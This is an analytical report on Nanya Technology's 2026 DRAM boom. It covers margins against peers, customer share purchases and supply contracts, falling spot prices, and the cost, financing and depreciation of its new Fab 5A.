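Two other Taiwanese makers of older memory had margins fairly close to Nanya's, so Nanya's margin probably did not come from something specific to the company, such as an unusual customer or a cheap factory.

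Winbond makes specialty DRAM, flash memory and, through a subsidiary, logic chips. Its gross margin was 66.2% in the second quarter of 2026 (Winbond, 2026). *Winbond profit surges 12-fold in 3Q26 as gross margin tops 70%* (Han, 2026) reported that the margin passed 70% in the third quarter, when revenue was 278% higher than a year earlier. In the second quarter alone, the average selling price of Winbond's custom memory line, which is mostly DRAM, roughly doubled. Winbond said this was partly due to a shift toward more expensive products, so prices of individual chips rose by less.

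Winbond also sells much of its memory to industries outside AI. Computer-related products brought in only 15% of its memory revenue that quarter, while consumer electronics brought in 28% and cars and industrial equipment together brought in another 28%. Winbond said strong AI demand drove its custom memory line, but makers of televisions and cars were also paying the higher prices.

Macronix makes NAND flash and NOR flash, which stores the code devices need to start up. It makes no DRAM, so its results are weaker evidence about the DRAM market, but they help show how higher prices drive growth when factories are full. Its gross margin rose from 64.4% in the second quarter to 70.5% in the third, according to 鉅亨網's *【旺宏法說會 AI 摘要】2026/10/27* (2026). The highest margin in any earlier boom was 48%. Management said that all of the current growth came from higher prices, because the factory was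 full.

Like the large makers, but on a smaller scale, Macronix also moved capacity to a product it considered more promising in the long term. It shifted from NOR to NAND and shipped 12% less NOR than in the previous quarter. NOR revenue still rose by 21%, which implies an average price increase of about 37%. The company expects to gain more business as Samsung and other large makers leave low-capacity NAND.

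When large manufacturers stop making an old product, the small ones that remain can earn margins of 70% or more, even in different kinds of memory. Nanya's margin is higher still, at 85.7%, probably in large part because it relies on DDR4. That reliance would also hurt Nanya most if DDR4 prices fell.

### What buyers pay

Server buyers have paid the most. In *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), TrendForce estimated in August that DRAM and NAND would take up 47% of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It expected their total spending to rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027.

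For every $100 the cloud companies spent in 2025, these forecasts imply that they would spend $198 in 2026, with $93 going to memory and $105 to everything else. In 2027 they would spend $297, with $202 going to memory and $95 to everything else. Memory makers would therefore receive slightly more than the entire increase in 2027, while spending on processors, buildings and power would fall by about 9%. Cloud companies might well cut their memory orders before accepting that. In November, TrendForce itself lowered its forecast of 2027 DRAM revenue, so the 68% share for memory that year is probably too high.

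A laptop with 16 gigabytes of DDR5 needs eight 16-gigabit chips. Those chips cost about $416 at October's benchmark contract price, up from less than half that at the end of 2025. A large PC maker probably pays less, but memory has still gone from a modest part of an ordinary laptop's cost to one of its most expensive components.

Phone makers face the same choice between raising prices and fitting less memory. Counterpoint links rising smartphone prices to higher component costs and expects the increases to affect price-sensitive buyers in emerging markets most, according to EconoTimes. TrendForce says the outlook for 2027 depends partly on whether manufacturers keep reducing the memory in their products, as reported in 金融界's *TrendForce：DRAM仍供不应求 NAND最早明年Q1开始降价* (2026). These reductions lower demand for memory, so they can ease the shortage without new factories.

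### Falling spot prices

Spot prices fell in November, led by DDR4. Sellers cut prices to clear their stock while buyers waited for further falls, according to 서's *D램·낸드 현물가격 약세…값 내려도 구매자 '관망'* (2026). A week later, DDR4 module prices also slipped. Even sellers who made very low offers won no extra orders, according to 东方财富网's *本周行业及渠道SSD、DDR4内存条价格调降* (2026), though most suppliers were unwilling to cut prices deeply and there was no general rush to sell.

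Contract prices can keep rising for a while because customers who reject an increase have to buy on the spot market, where memory is still more expensive. Once spot memory is cheaper, they will have a strong reason to refuse increases. To reach October's contract prices, DDR4 spot prices would have to fall another 36% from their late-November level, and DDR5 spot prices would have to fall 14%.

NAND flash has already reached that stage. Spot prices fell about 20%, and in November the contract price of a common NAND chip fell 8%, its first decline in 23 months, according to 东方财富网's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). Buyers had switched to other kinds of NAND because this one had become so expensive and hard to get. Companies that depend on DDR4 can't switch as easily, which gives Nanya some protection, but they can use up their stock instead of buying more.

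Analysts disagree about what the spot decline means. One told 이데일리 on 20 November that worries about it were excessive and that pessimism was close to its peak. The analyst expected the average DRAM prices of Samsung and SK Hynix to be 40% higher in 2027 than in 2026. Prices would barely have to rise after the end of 2026 to meet that forecast. If they rise 12.5% in the fourth quarter, after the reported rises of 80% and 40%, they will end 2026 about 39% above the average for the year.

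GF Securities is less optimistic about the market. It cut its 2027 forecasts after TrendForce judged that DRAM demand was weaker than expected. GF pointed to large Chinese cloud companies, which had ordered less server DRAM because they could not get enough AI processors to use with it. North American companies took the memory that the Chinese companies gave up, 권 reported. The order cuts have therefore left no memory unsold so far, but suppliers now depend more on North American buyers.

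### Use, stockpiling and double orders

A high price shows that buyers want more memory than the makers can supply. It does not show whether buyers want the memory for products they are about to build, are stockpiling it, or have placed the same order twice.

Stockpiling can cause large swings in orders even when memory use is steady. Suppose a manufacturer uses the same amount of memory every week and raises its stock from four weeks' supply to eight over a 13-week quarter. It has to buy 17 weeks' worth that quarter, or 31% more than it uses. If it later cuts its stock back to four weeks' supply over a quarter, it buys only nine weeks' worth, 47% less than in the quarter when it was stockpiling.

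Double ordering works in a similar way. A company that needs 100,000 chips and fears it will receive only half may order 100,000 from each of two suppliers, then cancel whatever it does not need. Each order comes from a real customer, but until the company cancels, the two orders add up to twice what it needs.

Shipment figures also can't show whether customers are using the chips or storing them, because full factories ship about the same number of bits in either case. Hoarding therefore raises the price but barely changes the volume. The makers' own stocks are no better as a guide. They were down to two to four weeks in October, according to 金融界's *DRAM涨价踩刹车！Q4涨幅从80%骤降至20%* (2026), as would be expected if buyers had moved the reserve into their own warehouses.

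Buyers have certainly done some stockpiling. TrendForce says conditions in 2027 will depend partly on how quickly Chinese cloud companies use up their inventories. Buyers on the spot market were drawing down stock in November, and Macronix expects its customers to keep rebuilding theirs in 2027, though perhaps on a smaller scale than in 2026. None of these sources gives a figure for the total amount stockpiled.

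Warnings of shortage can also encourage buyers to order early. In October, industry sources told DIGITIMES that supply from the leading makers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters (Han, 2026, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*), but TrendForce expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both could be right if the sources meant the supply left for customers without long-term agreements. These customers have good reason to order more than they need, and the makers cannot tell the excess orders from others until the customers cancel them.

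## What customers' contracts and share purchases show

A customer that orders the same chips from two suppliers can often cancel one order at little cost. Buying shares in the supplier, or signing a contract that forbids cancellation, commits more money and is therefore better evidence that the customer expects to need the memory. Four customers paid Nanya NT$78.72 billion for new shares in April 2026, and by October supply agreements covered 50% to 70% of its output. The terms of the share purchases are mostly public, but those of the supply agreements are mostly secret, and some of the agreements last only three months.

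### Four customers buy a tenth of Nanya

On 25 March 2026 Nanya announced a private placement, a sale of new shares to chosen investors instead of the public. The buyers were Sandisk and Kioxia, which make NAND flash and storage drives; Solidigm, a drive maker owned by SK Hynix; and Cisco, which makes networking equipment. They bought 351.6 million shares at NT$223.9 each. The sale closed on 8 April and gave them 10.19% of the company, according to Nanya Technology.

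| Buyer | Shares (million) | Price paid (NT$ billion) | Stake | Supply agreement announced with the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandisk | 138.7 | 31.05 | 4.0% | Yes, "multi-year" |
| Cisco | 71.5 | 16.01 | 2.1% | No |
| Solidigm | 71.4 | 15.98 | 2.1% | No |
| Kioxia | 70.0 | 15.67 | 2.0% | Yes, "long-term" |

GMT8 Press' *Four Giants Subscribe As Memory Manufacturer Confirms TWD 78.718 Billion Private Placement* gives the share counts, and The Star's *Nanya Technology shares surge 10% after $2.5 billion fundraising* (2026) reported the two supply agreements. Solidigm and Cisco may have agreements too. Nanya's slides mention supply agreements in connection with the placement but don't name the customers. In June, supply-chain sources said all four shareholders had reserved part of Nanya's third-quarter output, according to DIGITIMES's *南亞科DDR4私募大股東「底部支撐」 3Q26加劇緊缺推升合約價* (2026).

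Reports give the discount on the shares as either 15% or 1.15%, and both are correct. The placement price of NT$223.9 was 15% below the average for the previous 30 trading days, which works out at about NT$263. Nanya's shares had since fallen, and the price was only 1.15% below their NT$226.5 close on the day of the announcement.

In return for that small saving, the buyers gave up the right to sell their shares for three years. Sandisk's *Form 8-K* (2026), a US securities filing that includes the share purchase agreement, describes this lock-up, which Taiwanese law requires. An investor who wanted only the shares could have bought them on the stock exchange for about 1% more and sold them at any time, although an order as large as Sandisk's would have pushed the price up. The four companies therefore probably wanted something besides the shares, most likely a secure supply of DRAM.

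Besides raising money, Nanya wanted the placement to bring closer ties with customers and a place in the supply chain for AI data centres, according to its slides. It also said in them that it expected to pay for the new factory from its own funds, and at the end of March it had NT$68.5 billion more in cash than in long-term debt. Still, the proceeds could cover about 39% of the NT$200 billion that Nanya plans to spend in 2027.

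### Why drive makers need DRAM

How much DRAM an SSD needs depends mainly on the size of its index. A common design uses a 4-byte entry for every 4 kilobytes of data, so the index takes up about a thousandth of the drive's capacity. A 30-terabyte data-centre drive therefore needs about 30 gigabytes of DRAM, which would cost $825 at October's benchmark price for DDR4. Without that DRAM, the manufacturer can't sell the flash as a drive of that design. Having each entry cover a larger block makes the index smaller but slows down small writes.

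Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make both DRAM and NAND. Kioxia and Sandisk make only NAND, so they have to buy DRAM, often from companies that sell competing drives. During the shortage, Kioxia's usual suppliers could not provide enough DRAM, so it had to buy on the spot market at higher prices, according to Nikkei reporting cited in TrendForce's *NAND Leaders Bet on Taiwan’s DRAM Maker* (2026). Kioxia had never invested in another memory manufacturer before Nanya. It gave stable DRAM supply as a reason for the investment and said it expected its SSD business to keep growing with AI demand, according to Evertiq's *Kioxia to invest in Nanya Technology, secure long-term DRAM supply* (2026).

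Kioxia also had a research interest, since it is developing a new type of DRAM with Nanya, as 三立新聞網's *工程師盜竊HKMG技術 南亞科說明* reported in October. Its stake therefore reflects more than a judgement about how long the shortage will last.

Paying US$1 billion for a stake in a DRAM supplier is new for drive makers, though they have signed long supply contracts before. SK Hynix agreed to supply Sandisk with DRAM for several years when the two companies settled a trade-secrets lawsuit that Sandisk had filed against it in 2014. Those agreements ran until March 2023, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Sandisk*.

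Solidigm's purchase is the most surprising because its parent, SK Hynix, is the world's second-largest DRAM maker, with about 13 times Nanya's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, described the investment as part of a group strategy to combine DRAM and NAND, but that does not explain why Solidigm would need a supplier outside the group.

Liu Pei-chen, an economist at the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, expected SK Hynix to use Nanya's technology to develop HBM, according to Focus Taiwan's *SK Hynix, 3 other tech giants to take stakes in Nanya Technology* (2026). This seems unlikely, since SK Hynix already supplies HBM for Nvidia's processors and Nanya makes no standard HBM.

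A simpler explanation is that SK Hynix earns more by using its factories for HBM and server memory than by making older DRAM for its subsidiary's drives. Neither company has confirmed this. If it is right, the subsidiary, which has inside knowledge of SK Hynix's plans, does not expect the group to resume making older memory in large quantities, which would be good news for Nanya.

Cisco also has much to lose from a DRAM shortage, because its switches and routers contain DRAM that is expensive to remove from their designs.

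### How much the share purchases prove

The buyers' four stakes were worth NT$144.5 billion at the close on 3 November, 84% more than they had paid. Nanya's shares had fallen by the daily limit of 10% that day, to NT$411, the Taiwanese news site Newtalk reported. The price would have had to fall another 46% before the buyers lost money.

The shares also work as insurance. When DRAM prices rise, Sandisk pays more for memory, but its stake in a DRAM maker gains value. By early November its paper profit was about NT$26 billion, or roughly US$800 million, which would offset a good deal of extra spending on memory. A company might buy such insurance even if it thought a long shortage was possible rather than likely. The shares could also prove a good investment even if Sandisk needed less DRAM than it expected.

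The purchases are stronger evidence because a lock-up prevents the buyers from selling until about the second quarter of 2029, well after the new factory should have started production. If DRAM prices peak in 2027 and then collapse, the buyers will still hold the shares when the profits disappear. They must have thought Nanya would be worth owning through the next downturn, or that the supply was worth the risk.

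Brokers seem to expect a downturn at some point. According to 唐, in *狂賺12個股本！南亞科11月營收連13月創高 法人最新目標價一次看*, three Taiwanese brokers forecast in December that Nanya would earn more than NT$100 a share in 2027, and their highest target price was NT$470. That target is less than five times the earnings they forecast for that year. Investors usually pay so little for earnings only when they doubt they will last.

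Buying shares does not itself oblige anyone to buy memory. The published part of Sandisk's agreement, which has several passages blacked out, contains no commitment to buy or supply DRAM. The supply arrangement is a separate contract, which Sandisk described in two sentences and did not file. US rules generally let companies keep ordinary purchase contracts private unless their business depends heavily on them, so Sandisk's decision not to file may mean that Nanya is a useful supplier but not an essential one.

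### Contracts for three months or three years

In July Lee said agreements with customers covered 50% of Nanya's capacity. The English headline of Han's article described this as "long-term capacity", but Lee included both long- and short-term agreements. The Chinese report from DIGITIMES uses the phrase 長、短期LTA, literally "long- and short-term LTAs", although LTA stands for "long-term agreement".

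By October, agreements covered 50% to 70% of Nanya's output and ran from three months to three years, 林 reported. A three-month agreement is little different from an ordinary quarterly contract. If agreements cover 60% of output and half of that is on three-month terms, customers have committed to buy only 30% of output beyond the current quarter. Nanya has not published the split between three-month and longer agreements.

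The length matters because Fab 5A will sell nothing before late 2027.

| Length of a contract signed in October 2026 | Ends | Planned state of Fab 5A by then |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | January 2027 | Equipment starting to arrive |
| One year | October 2027 | Starting production |
| Three years | October 2029 | Above or near 30,000 wafers a month, with 50,000 due in 2030 |

A three-month contract signed in October 2026 does not protect the new factory. Even a three-year contract would end before the factory reaches Lee's target size, and Nanya would still have years of depreciation to record.

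Lee said in October that many customers with three-month agreements wanted to extend them to three years or longer, and that talks were continuing. Lee also said that customer demand had secured most of the capacity Nanya would add. This may refer to signed contracts, promises or forecasts from customers. It is a weaker claim than saying that customers have agreed to buy a set number of chips from the factory at a set price.

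In June, DIGITIMES's supply-chain sources said that large customers asking for long-term supply had offered firmer terms, promising to make their orders non-cancellable and non-returnable. A customer on these terms has to pay for what it orders even if it no longer needs it, which makes double ordering expensive. The customers' names and the quantities are not public, and a promise made while negotiating may not end up in the contract. Nanya might also waive the terms in a slump to keep a customer's business.

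Reservations by shareholders and large customers do not increase a full factory's output, so they leave less memory for everyone else. *DDR4 shortage tightens as Nanya capacity fills and prices climb* (Han, 2026) reports, citing sources, that this was pushing contract prices higher. Some of the price increase may therefore reflect a rush to reserve memory, which would ease once customers felt sure of their supply.

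### What the June expiries reveal about prices

A supply agreement can fix the price, or it can reserve a quantity and let the two sides renegotiate the price every quarter. Suppose a customer agrees to buy 1,000 units a quarter for three years, and the market price falls from $10 to $4. Nanya still receives $10,000 a quarter if the price is fixed, but only $4,000 if it follows the market. Both agreements keep the factory busy, but only the fixed price protects Nanya's profit.

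At least some of Nanya's older agreements held prices down. Lee said their expiry was the main reason for the third-quarter price jump, according to 三立新聞網's *南亞科宣布Q3獎金 屏東新產能規劃曝*.

Nanya's monthly sales allow a rough estimate of how its old contract prices compared with what other customers paid. Revenue rose 49% from June to July. The estimate assumes that shipments were the same in both months, that half of June's shipments were under old contracts, and that every customer paid the same new price in July. If the new price was what other customers had paid in June, the old contract price was about 34% of that amount. If the new price was 20% higher, the old contract price was about 61% of what other customers had paid in June. In both cases, customers with old contracts had been getting a large discount, and Nanya had been missing much of the gain from rising prices.

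If market prices fell, fixed contract prices would benefit Nanya until the contracts expired. But it is not known whether the newer agreements fix prices, set upper and lower limits or follow the market. The price caps common elsewhere in the industry protect the customer. Nanya would need a minimum price to protect its factory, and it has not said whether it has one.

October's sales are weak evidence of how many contracts follow the market. Three-month contracts that began in July would have come up for renewal in October, when industry contract prices were rising by 10% to 15%, yet Nanya's revenue rose by only 3.1%. Shipments fell that month by an unpublished amount, so the share of sales at new prices is uncertain. It would be about a quarter if shipments had been steady, but could be about two-thirds if they fell by 5%. The slow growth in the autumn is therefore compatible with a large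 share of long contracts, but does not prove it.

### What AI customers buy

Lee said in October that AI infrastructure brought in more than 20% of Nanya's revenue. The category covers servers, networking, storage and system management, so it probably includes some equipment that has little to do with AI. Nanya's slides name three main uses for its DDR4, low-power DDR4 and DDR5 in AI data centres, besides the memory in the servers themselves:

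- Enterprise SSDs, the storage drives that Sandisk, Kioxia and Solidigm sell to data centres.
- Network cards, which connect servers to each other. The more advanced cards have their own processors and memory.
- Baseboard management controllers, small computers built into servers that let staff monitor and restart the machines remotely, even when the main processor is off.

A management controller needs perhaps a gigabyte or two of DRAM, a trivial part of the cost of an AI server, so the server's maker will pay almost any price for that memory but won't buy much of it.

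A fifth of third-quarter revenue is about NT$27 billion, more than Nanya's entire revenue in the same quarter of 2025. Most of that growth came from higher prices. AI infrastructure's share of revenue was already above 20% in the first half of 2026, and Nanya hasn't given a more exact figure since. Sales to AI infrastructure have evidently grown fast, but the published figures don't show them growing faster than the company's other sales.

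Taiwanese brokers expect server-related products to bring in more than 60% of sales by 2027, The Next Web reported in July. If sales to other customers stayed the same, server-related sales would have to grow sixfold, from a quarter of other sales to one and a half times as much. Nanya will have almost no extra capacity before the end of 2027, so at unchanged prices it would have to triple the memory it sells for servers and halve what it sells to everyone else. A 60% share by 2027 looks far too high on Lee's definition, but the brokers may be using a broader one. Lee expects the share to rise between 2027 and 2029 but has given no target.

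The shareholders also make Nanya more dependent on AI than the 20% figure indicates, because drive makers and Cisco buy memory partly to build equipment for the same cloud companies. If those companies cut spending, orders from several of Nanya's largest partners could fall together, even though each has its own contract.

### Custom memory that resembles HBM

Reports that Nanya is entering the HBM market and reports that it makes no HBM are mostly about the same product, UltraWIO (short for "ultra-wide input/output"). Like HBM, UltraWIO stacks memory and has very many data lines. But HBM follows standards set by JEDEC, the industry body for memory, while Nanya designs UltraWIO for a particular customer's chip, according to TrendForce's *Nanya Tech Reportedly Starts Custom AI Memory Trial* (2026).

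Trial production of some products had begun by March 2026, and Nanya mentioned initial revenue in its slides for the first quarter. In October Lee said the company was shipping small volumes and customers' tests were going well. The products are for data centres and devices outside them, a broader range of uses than the edge AI described in earlier reports.

Nanya does not yet do its own wafer-to-wafer bonding, which joins whole wafers together before they are cut into chips. It plans to bring this step into its own packaging plant later, but Lee said shipments did not have to wait for the plant, according to 三立新聞網's *南亞科客製DRAM出貨 未來規劃曝*.

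Custom memory could tie customers to Nanya more firmly than a contract for DDR4, because a company that has designed its chip around UltraWIO can't simply switch to Samsung. But Nanya also depends on the customer, since it can't sell memory made for one customer's chip to anyone else if that chip fails. UltraWIO shipments are still small, so they account for almost none of the profit in 2026 and do little yet to justify a new factory.

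### Talks with further investors

In July Lee did not rule out a fifth strategic partner. By October some customers were negotiating share purchases to secure supply, which suggests that others want what the first four buyers got.

A new investor would probably have to pay much more than the first four did. At a 15% discount to the closing price on 3 November, a share would cost about NT$349, 56% more than they paid. They bought when Nanya's quarterly revenue was about a third of what it later became. An investor who paid the higher price and accepted another three-year lock-up would take a much greater risk that the boom ends before the lock-up does, so the purchase would be stronger evidence of lasting demand than the April placement.

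## What the budgets and building plans for the new factory show

Nanya's customers paid NT$78.7 billion for their shares, but the company could spend several times that on the new factory. On 5 August 2026 its board approved capital spending of up to NT$346.6 billion for 2026 to 2029, and the finished factory would cost nearly NT$480 billion. Nanya had spent very little of this by the middle of 2026. The heaviest spending falls in 2027, so the company could still build a much smaller factory than the one it describes.

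### Five years of waiting

Nanya announced the factory in April 2021 as an NT$300 billion (US$10.6 billion) plant, Focus Taiwan reported, and first aimed to start production there in 2024. Then DRAM prices fell and the company lost money for two years. Its capital spending averaged NT$14.2 billion a year from 2023 to 2025, and at that rate the company would need about 21 years to spend NT$300 billion.

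Nanya also spent less than it budgeted. It cut its 2024 budget from NT$26 billion to NT$20 billion, according to Quartr's *Nanya Technology (2408) Q3 2024 earnings summary*, and spent NT$16.1 billion. It planned to spend NT$16 billion in 2025 and expected no major new capacity until 2027, according to Quartr's *Nanya Technology (2408) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. It spent NT$13.4 billion in 2025.

As late as October 2025 Nanya expected its 2026 spending to "stay low", according to *Nanya Q3 2025 Earnings* (2025), a set of notes on the company's earnings call posted on a Motley Fool investors' forum. Three months later it planned to spend NT$50 billion, and the factory kept growing after that:

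| Date of plan | Next stage (wafers per month) | Largest size (wafers per month) | Total cost | Start of production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 15,000–20,000 | – | – | First half of 2027 |
| March 2026 | – | 45,000 | More than US$10 billion | Second half of 2027 |
| July 2026 | 30,000 in 2028 | 45,000 | About NT$480 billion | – |
| August 2026 | 30,000 in 2028, 35,900 in 2029 | About 45,000 | About US$16 billion | Second half of 2027 |
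| October 2026 | 30,000 in 2028 | 50,000 in 2030 | Nearly NT$480 billion | – |

The January figures are from Alpha Spread, which summarises earnings calls, and from Han and Strom. TrendForce reported the March and August plans, Tom's Hardware reported the July plan, and 三立新聞網 reported the October plan.

The factory's first stage roughly doubled between January and August, while the start of production slipped by about half a year. Nanya's quarterly revenue more than quadrupled between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. The plan has followed DRAM prices down and then up, so its size is a better guide to the market in 2026 than to demand in 2030.

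The two cost estimates from the summer, US$16 billion and NT$480 billion, differ slightly. At July's exchange rate of about NT$32 to the dollar, US$16 billion is NT$516 billion. Nanya may have used a rate of NT$30 to the dollar, which would make the two estimates equal.

### From an empty building to chips that customers accept

Nanya assigned 70% of its original 2026 budget to the clean room and other construction and 30% to equipment for processing wafers, according to Quartr's *Nanya Technology (2408) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). That is about NT$36 billion and NT$16 billion of the NT$52 billion total. The clean room needs filters to remove dust from the air and pipes for very pure water, gases and chemicals. It is built inside a shell with floors stiff enough to keep vibration away from the machines.

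The first machines should arrive in the first quarter of 2027. Technicians then have to connect each one to its supplies, calibrate it and run trial wafers through the whole line. The factory can start small, provided it has at least one machine for every step, and Nanya can then raise output in stages by adding machines in the same building.

Production is due to start in the second half of 2027, meaning that the first wafers will enter the line then. A DRAM wafer goes through many hundreds of steps over roughly three months, and the chips then need packaging and testing. A wafer that enters the line in September 2027 would become finished chips around the end of the year. Many of the early chips will be defective, and engineers will need time to find out why.

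Customers also have to qualify and verify new designs and new process generations, according to Quartr's *Nanya Technology (2408) UBS Taiwan Summit 2025 summary*. In February 2021, Nanya planned a trial run of its first 10-nanometre-class process for the end of that year and expected the process to contribute to production in early 2022, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Nanya was working in an existing factory then. It will probably need at least a few months in a new one with untried machines, so Fab 5A is unlikely to bring in much revenue before 2028.

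Late equipment could push that date back. In October Nanya told investors that suppliers were taking longer to deliver and raising their prices, and that it was negotiating with them, according to 三立新聞網. Nanya is a small customer competing with much larger manufacturers for the same machines, and one missing type of machine can delay a whole production line.

### Smaller cells and EUV

Fab 5A will start by making DDR5, DDR4 and low-power DDR4 with 1b, Nanya's second 10-nanometre-class process. By summer 2026 the company had started trial production of the next process, 1c, and was still developing 1d, according to TrendForce. The plan for the factory also includes 1e.

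Nanya's generation names do not match those of the large manufacturers. Samsung and SK Hynix went through 1x, 1y, 1z and 1a before 1b, so 1b is their fifth generation but Nanya's second. The new factory will therefore open with technology several years behind the leaders'. This matters less for DDR4, which the leaders are abandoning, than for DDR5, where Nanya would have to match their costs.

Each new process makes the memory cells smaller, so a wafer holds more bits. If a new process puts 30% more bits on each wafer and makes the wafer 10% more expensive to process, the cost per bit falls by about 15% (1.10 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.85). Output in bits also rises by 30% with the same number of wafers, so the factory could keep adding supply after it reaches its full wafer capacity.

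Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) helps to print these smaller patterns. A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto the wafer, and light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, against 193 nanometres for the most advanced older machines. To print very fine patterns, those older machines must split one layer into several exposures, each with its own processing steps, while EUV can often print the layer in one exposure. But EUV machines cost well over US$100 million each, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

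The new factory's first wafers probably won't need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. In the spring of 2026, Nanya Technology listed EUV among the technologies it was still developing, alongside its 1c and 1d manufacturing processes. If those processes are delayed, the company could put off buying some of its most expensive machines.

Such a delay is quite possible. Nanya planned its first 10-nanometre-class trial run for the end of 2021 and had its third process, 1c, in trial production by the summer of 2026. That is more than two years per generation. At that pace, 1e would reach trial production in about 2031, after the factory should be full. Nanya expects to move faster and to start trial production of 1d soon.

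### How the sums fit together

The various totals cover different periods, and only some of them have the board's approval.

| Item | NT$ billion | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company spending, 2023–2025 | 42.7 | Spent |
| Company budget for 2026 | up to 69.7 | Approved on 5 August |
| Plan for 2027 | 200 or somewhat more | No annual budget announced |
| Left for 2028 and 2029 | about 77 or less | Calculated from the ceiling |
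| Ceiling for 2026–2029 | 346.6 | Approved on 5 August |
| Finished factory, beyond the ceiling | about 133 | No approval announced |
| Finished factory | nearly 480 | Lee's estimate |

The ceiling covers the first phase of Fab 5A, with a capacity of 35,900 wafers a month, and includes EUV machines, according to 三立新聞網's *快訊／南亞科董事會 四大利多必看* (2026). The annual budget covers the whole company, including its existing factory, so the amount left for 2028 and 2029 may be somewhat larger than the table shows. If Lee's total includes money spent on the building before 2026, the amount above the ceiling is smaller.

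Subtracting the 2026 budget from the ceiling leaves NT$276.9 billion for the following three years, which would cover a 2027 budget of NT$200 billion. The board has therefore approved enough money for the plan Lee described in July, but by early December Nanya had not announced that it had approved a 2027 annual budget.

The lack of a 2027 budget fits Nanya's past timing and is not a sign of hesitation. The board approved the 2021 budget on 26 February 2021 and the 2026 budget on 4 March 2026. If it keeps to this pattern, it will decide on the 2027 budget around February or March 2027, when the first machines should be arriving.

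Nanya raised its 2026 budget in August to speed up work on the factory, according to *Nanya Technology raises 2026 capex 34% to accelerate Fab 5A build-out* (Han, 2026). Most of the extra NT$17.7 billion was for advance payments on construction and important equipment. Some of the increase may therefore be spending brought forward from 2027 rather than added to the total.

Nanya spent NT$2.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or 4% of the raised budget. Its second-quarter spending on buildings and equipment can only be estimated, at about NT$5 billion. The estimate is based on second-quarter free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) of NT$51.0 billion, according to Quartr. It assumes that cash from operations exceeded net income by NT$5.5 billion, as it did in the first quarter.

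On that estimate, Nanya would have to spend about NT$62 billion in the second half of the year to use its whole budget, more than four times what it spent in all of 2025. Advance payments make such a jump possible, because Nanya can pay deposits much faster than it can build. But it spent less than it budgeted in both 2024 and 2025, and may well do so again.

### What a unit of capacity costs

At NT$480 billion for 45,000 wafers a month, the new factory would cost NT$10.7 million, or about US$330,000, per wafer of monthly capacity. The first phase would cost slightly less per wafer, at NT$9.7 million (NT$346.6 billion ÷ 35,900).

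The 2027 budget also looks about right for the schedule by this measure. If Nanya spends NT$69.7 billion in 2026 and NT$200 billion in 2027, the total of about NT$270 billion comes to NT$9.0 million for each of the 30,000 wafers it wants to process every month in 2028. The money would buy most of the equipment for that stage, and the smaller sums left for 2028 and 2029 would pay for the next 5,900 wafers a month and newer processes.

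In October, Lee raised the factory's planned full capacity from 45,000 to 50,000 wafers a month but left the estimated total cost at nearly NT$480 billion. That lowers the cost per wafer of monthly capacity by a tenth, even though equipment suppliers are raising their prices. At July's rate of NT$10.7 million, the larger factory would cost about NT$533 billion. Nanya may have found a way to fit more machines into the same clean room, or the estimate may be out of date.

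These sums are easier to judge per chip. One unit of capacity processes 12 wafers a year, or 120 in ten years at full capacity. Recovering the original investment over that period takes about NT$89,000, or US$2,750, per wafer. If a wafer yields 1,000 good 16-gigabit DDR5 chips, a plausible round number for such a process, that is US$2.75 a chip.

At October's benchmark price of about $52, the factory's cost would be roughly 5% of each chip's price. If prices fell by 90%, about the drop that would return Nanya's average price to its spring 2025 level, the same chip would sell for $5.20. The factory's cost would be more than half of that, before materials, electricity or wages. The calculation also leaves out interest and assumes that the factory is never idle, although factories often run below capacity in a slump.

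### Depreciation from 2028

The factory will raise Nanya's reported costs before it earns much. A company starts to depreciate an asset only when it is ready for use, so deposits and half-finished buildings add nothing to depreciation. Most of what Nanya spends in 2026 and 2027 will therefore appear in its costs for 2028 and later.

Nanya Technology owned property, plant and equipment worth NT$87.3 billion at the end of March 2026 and recorded NT$2.86 billion of depreciation in that quarter. Adding NT$200 billion would more than triple the value of its buildings and machines. How much this would raise quarterly depreciation depends on how long the company assumes the new assets will last. Chipmakers generally assume five to ten years for equipment and much longer for buildings.

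The table applies several assumptions to NT$200 billion of new assets. It starts from Nanya's second-quarter 2026 costs of NT$16.9 billion and its gross margin of 79.5%, which would fall to 59% if prices halved.

| Assumed life of the new assets | Added depreciation per quarter (NT$ billion) | As a share of second-quarter costs | Gross margin at second-quarter prices | Gross margin at half those prices |
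|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 years | 10.0 | 59% | 67% | 35% |
| All 7 years | 7.1 | 42% | 71% | 42% |
| All 10 years | 5.0 | 30% | 73% | 47% |
| A quarter of the money 30 years, the rest 7 | 5.8 | 34% | 72% | 45% |

Nanya could absorb any of these amounts at second-quarter prices, but if prices fell to half that level, the amounts would reduce its margin by 12 to 24 percentage points.

The last two columns leave out sales from the new factory, so they show a bad early period when the machines are ready but produce few chips that customers will buy. As output rises, the factory will bring in revenue. A full factory would have a lower cost per chip, but total depreciation would be larger. Under the mixed assumption in the last row, the whole NT$480 billion would add about NT$13.9 billion of depreciation a quarter, nearly five times what Nanya recorded at the start of 2026.

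Because Nanya will already have paid for the machines, it could report a loss in a slump and still bring in more cash than it spent running the factory. Such a loss would not force it to stop production, but it would mean the investment was not paying for itself.

### Where the money comes from

At the end of June 2026, Nanya held NT$216.8 billion in cash, or NT$198.4 billion after subtracting debt. (Quartr's summary calls the second figure cash, but compares it with a first-quarter figure that Nanya calculated after subtracting debt.) The company is starting this project from a far stronger financial position than it had at the end of 2013, when it had net debt of NT$71.3 billion.

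Profits from the boom would raise Nanya's net cash to roughly NT$306 billion by the end of the year. This estimate adds third-quarter net income of NT$87.6 billion and the investors' fourth-quarter estimate of about NT$87 billion to June's net cash, then subtracts the remaining NT$62 billion of the 2026 budget and about NT$5 billion for the 2025 dividend.

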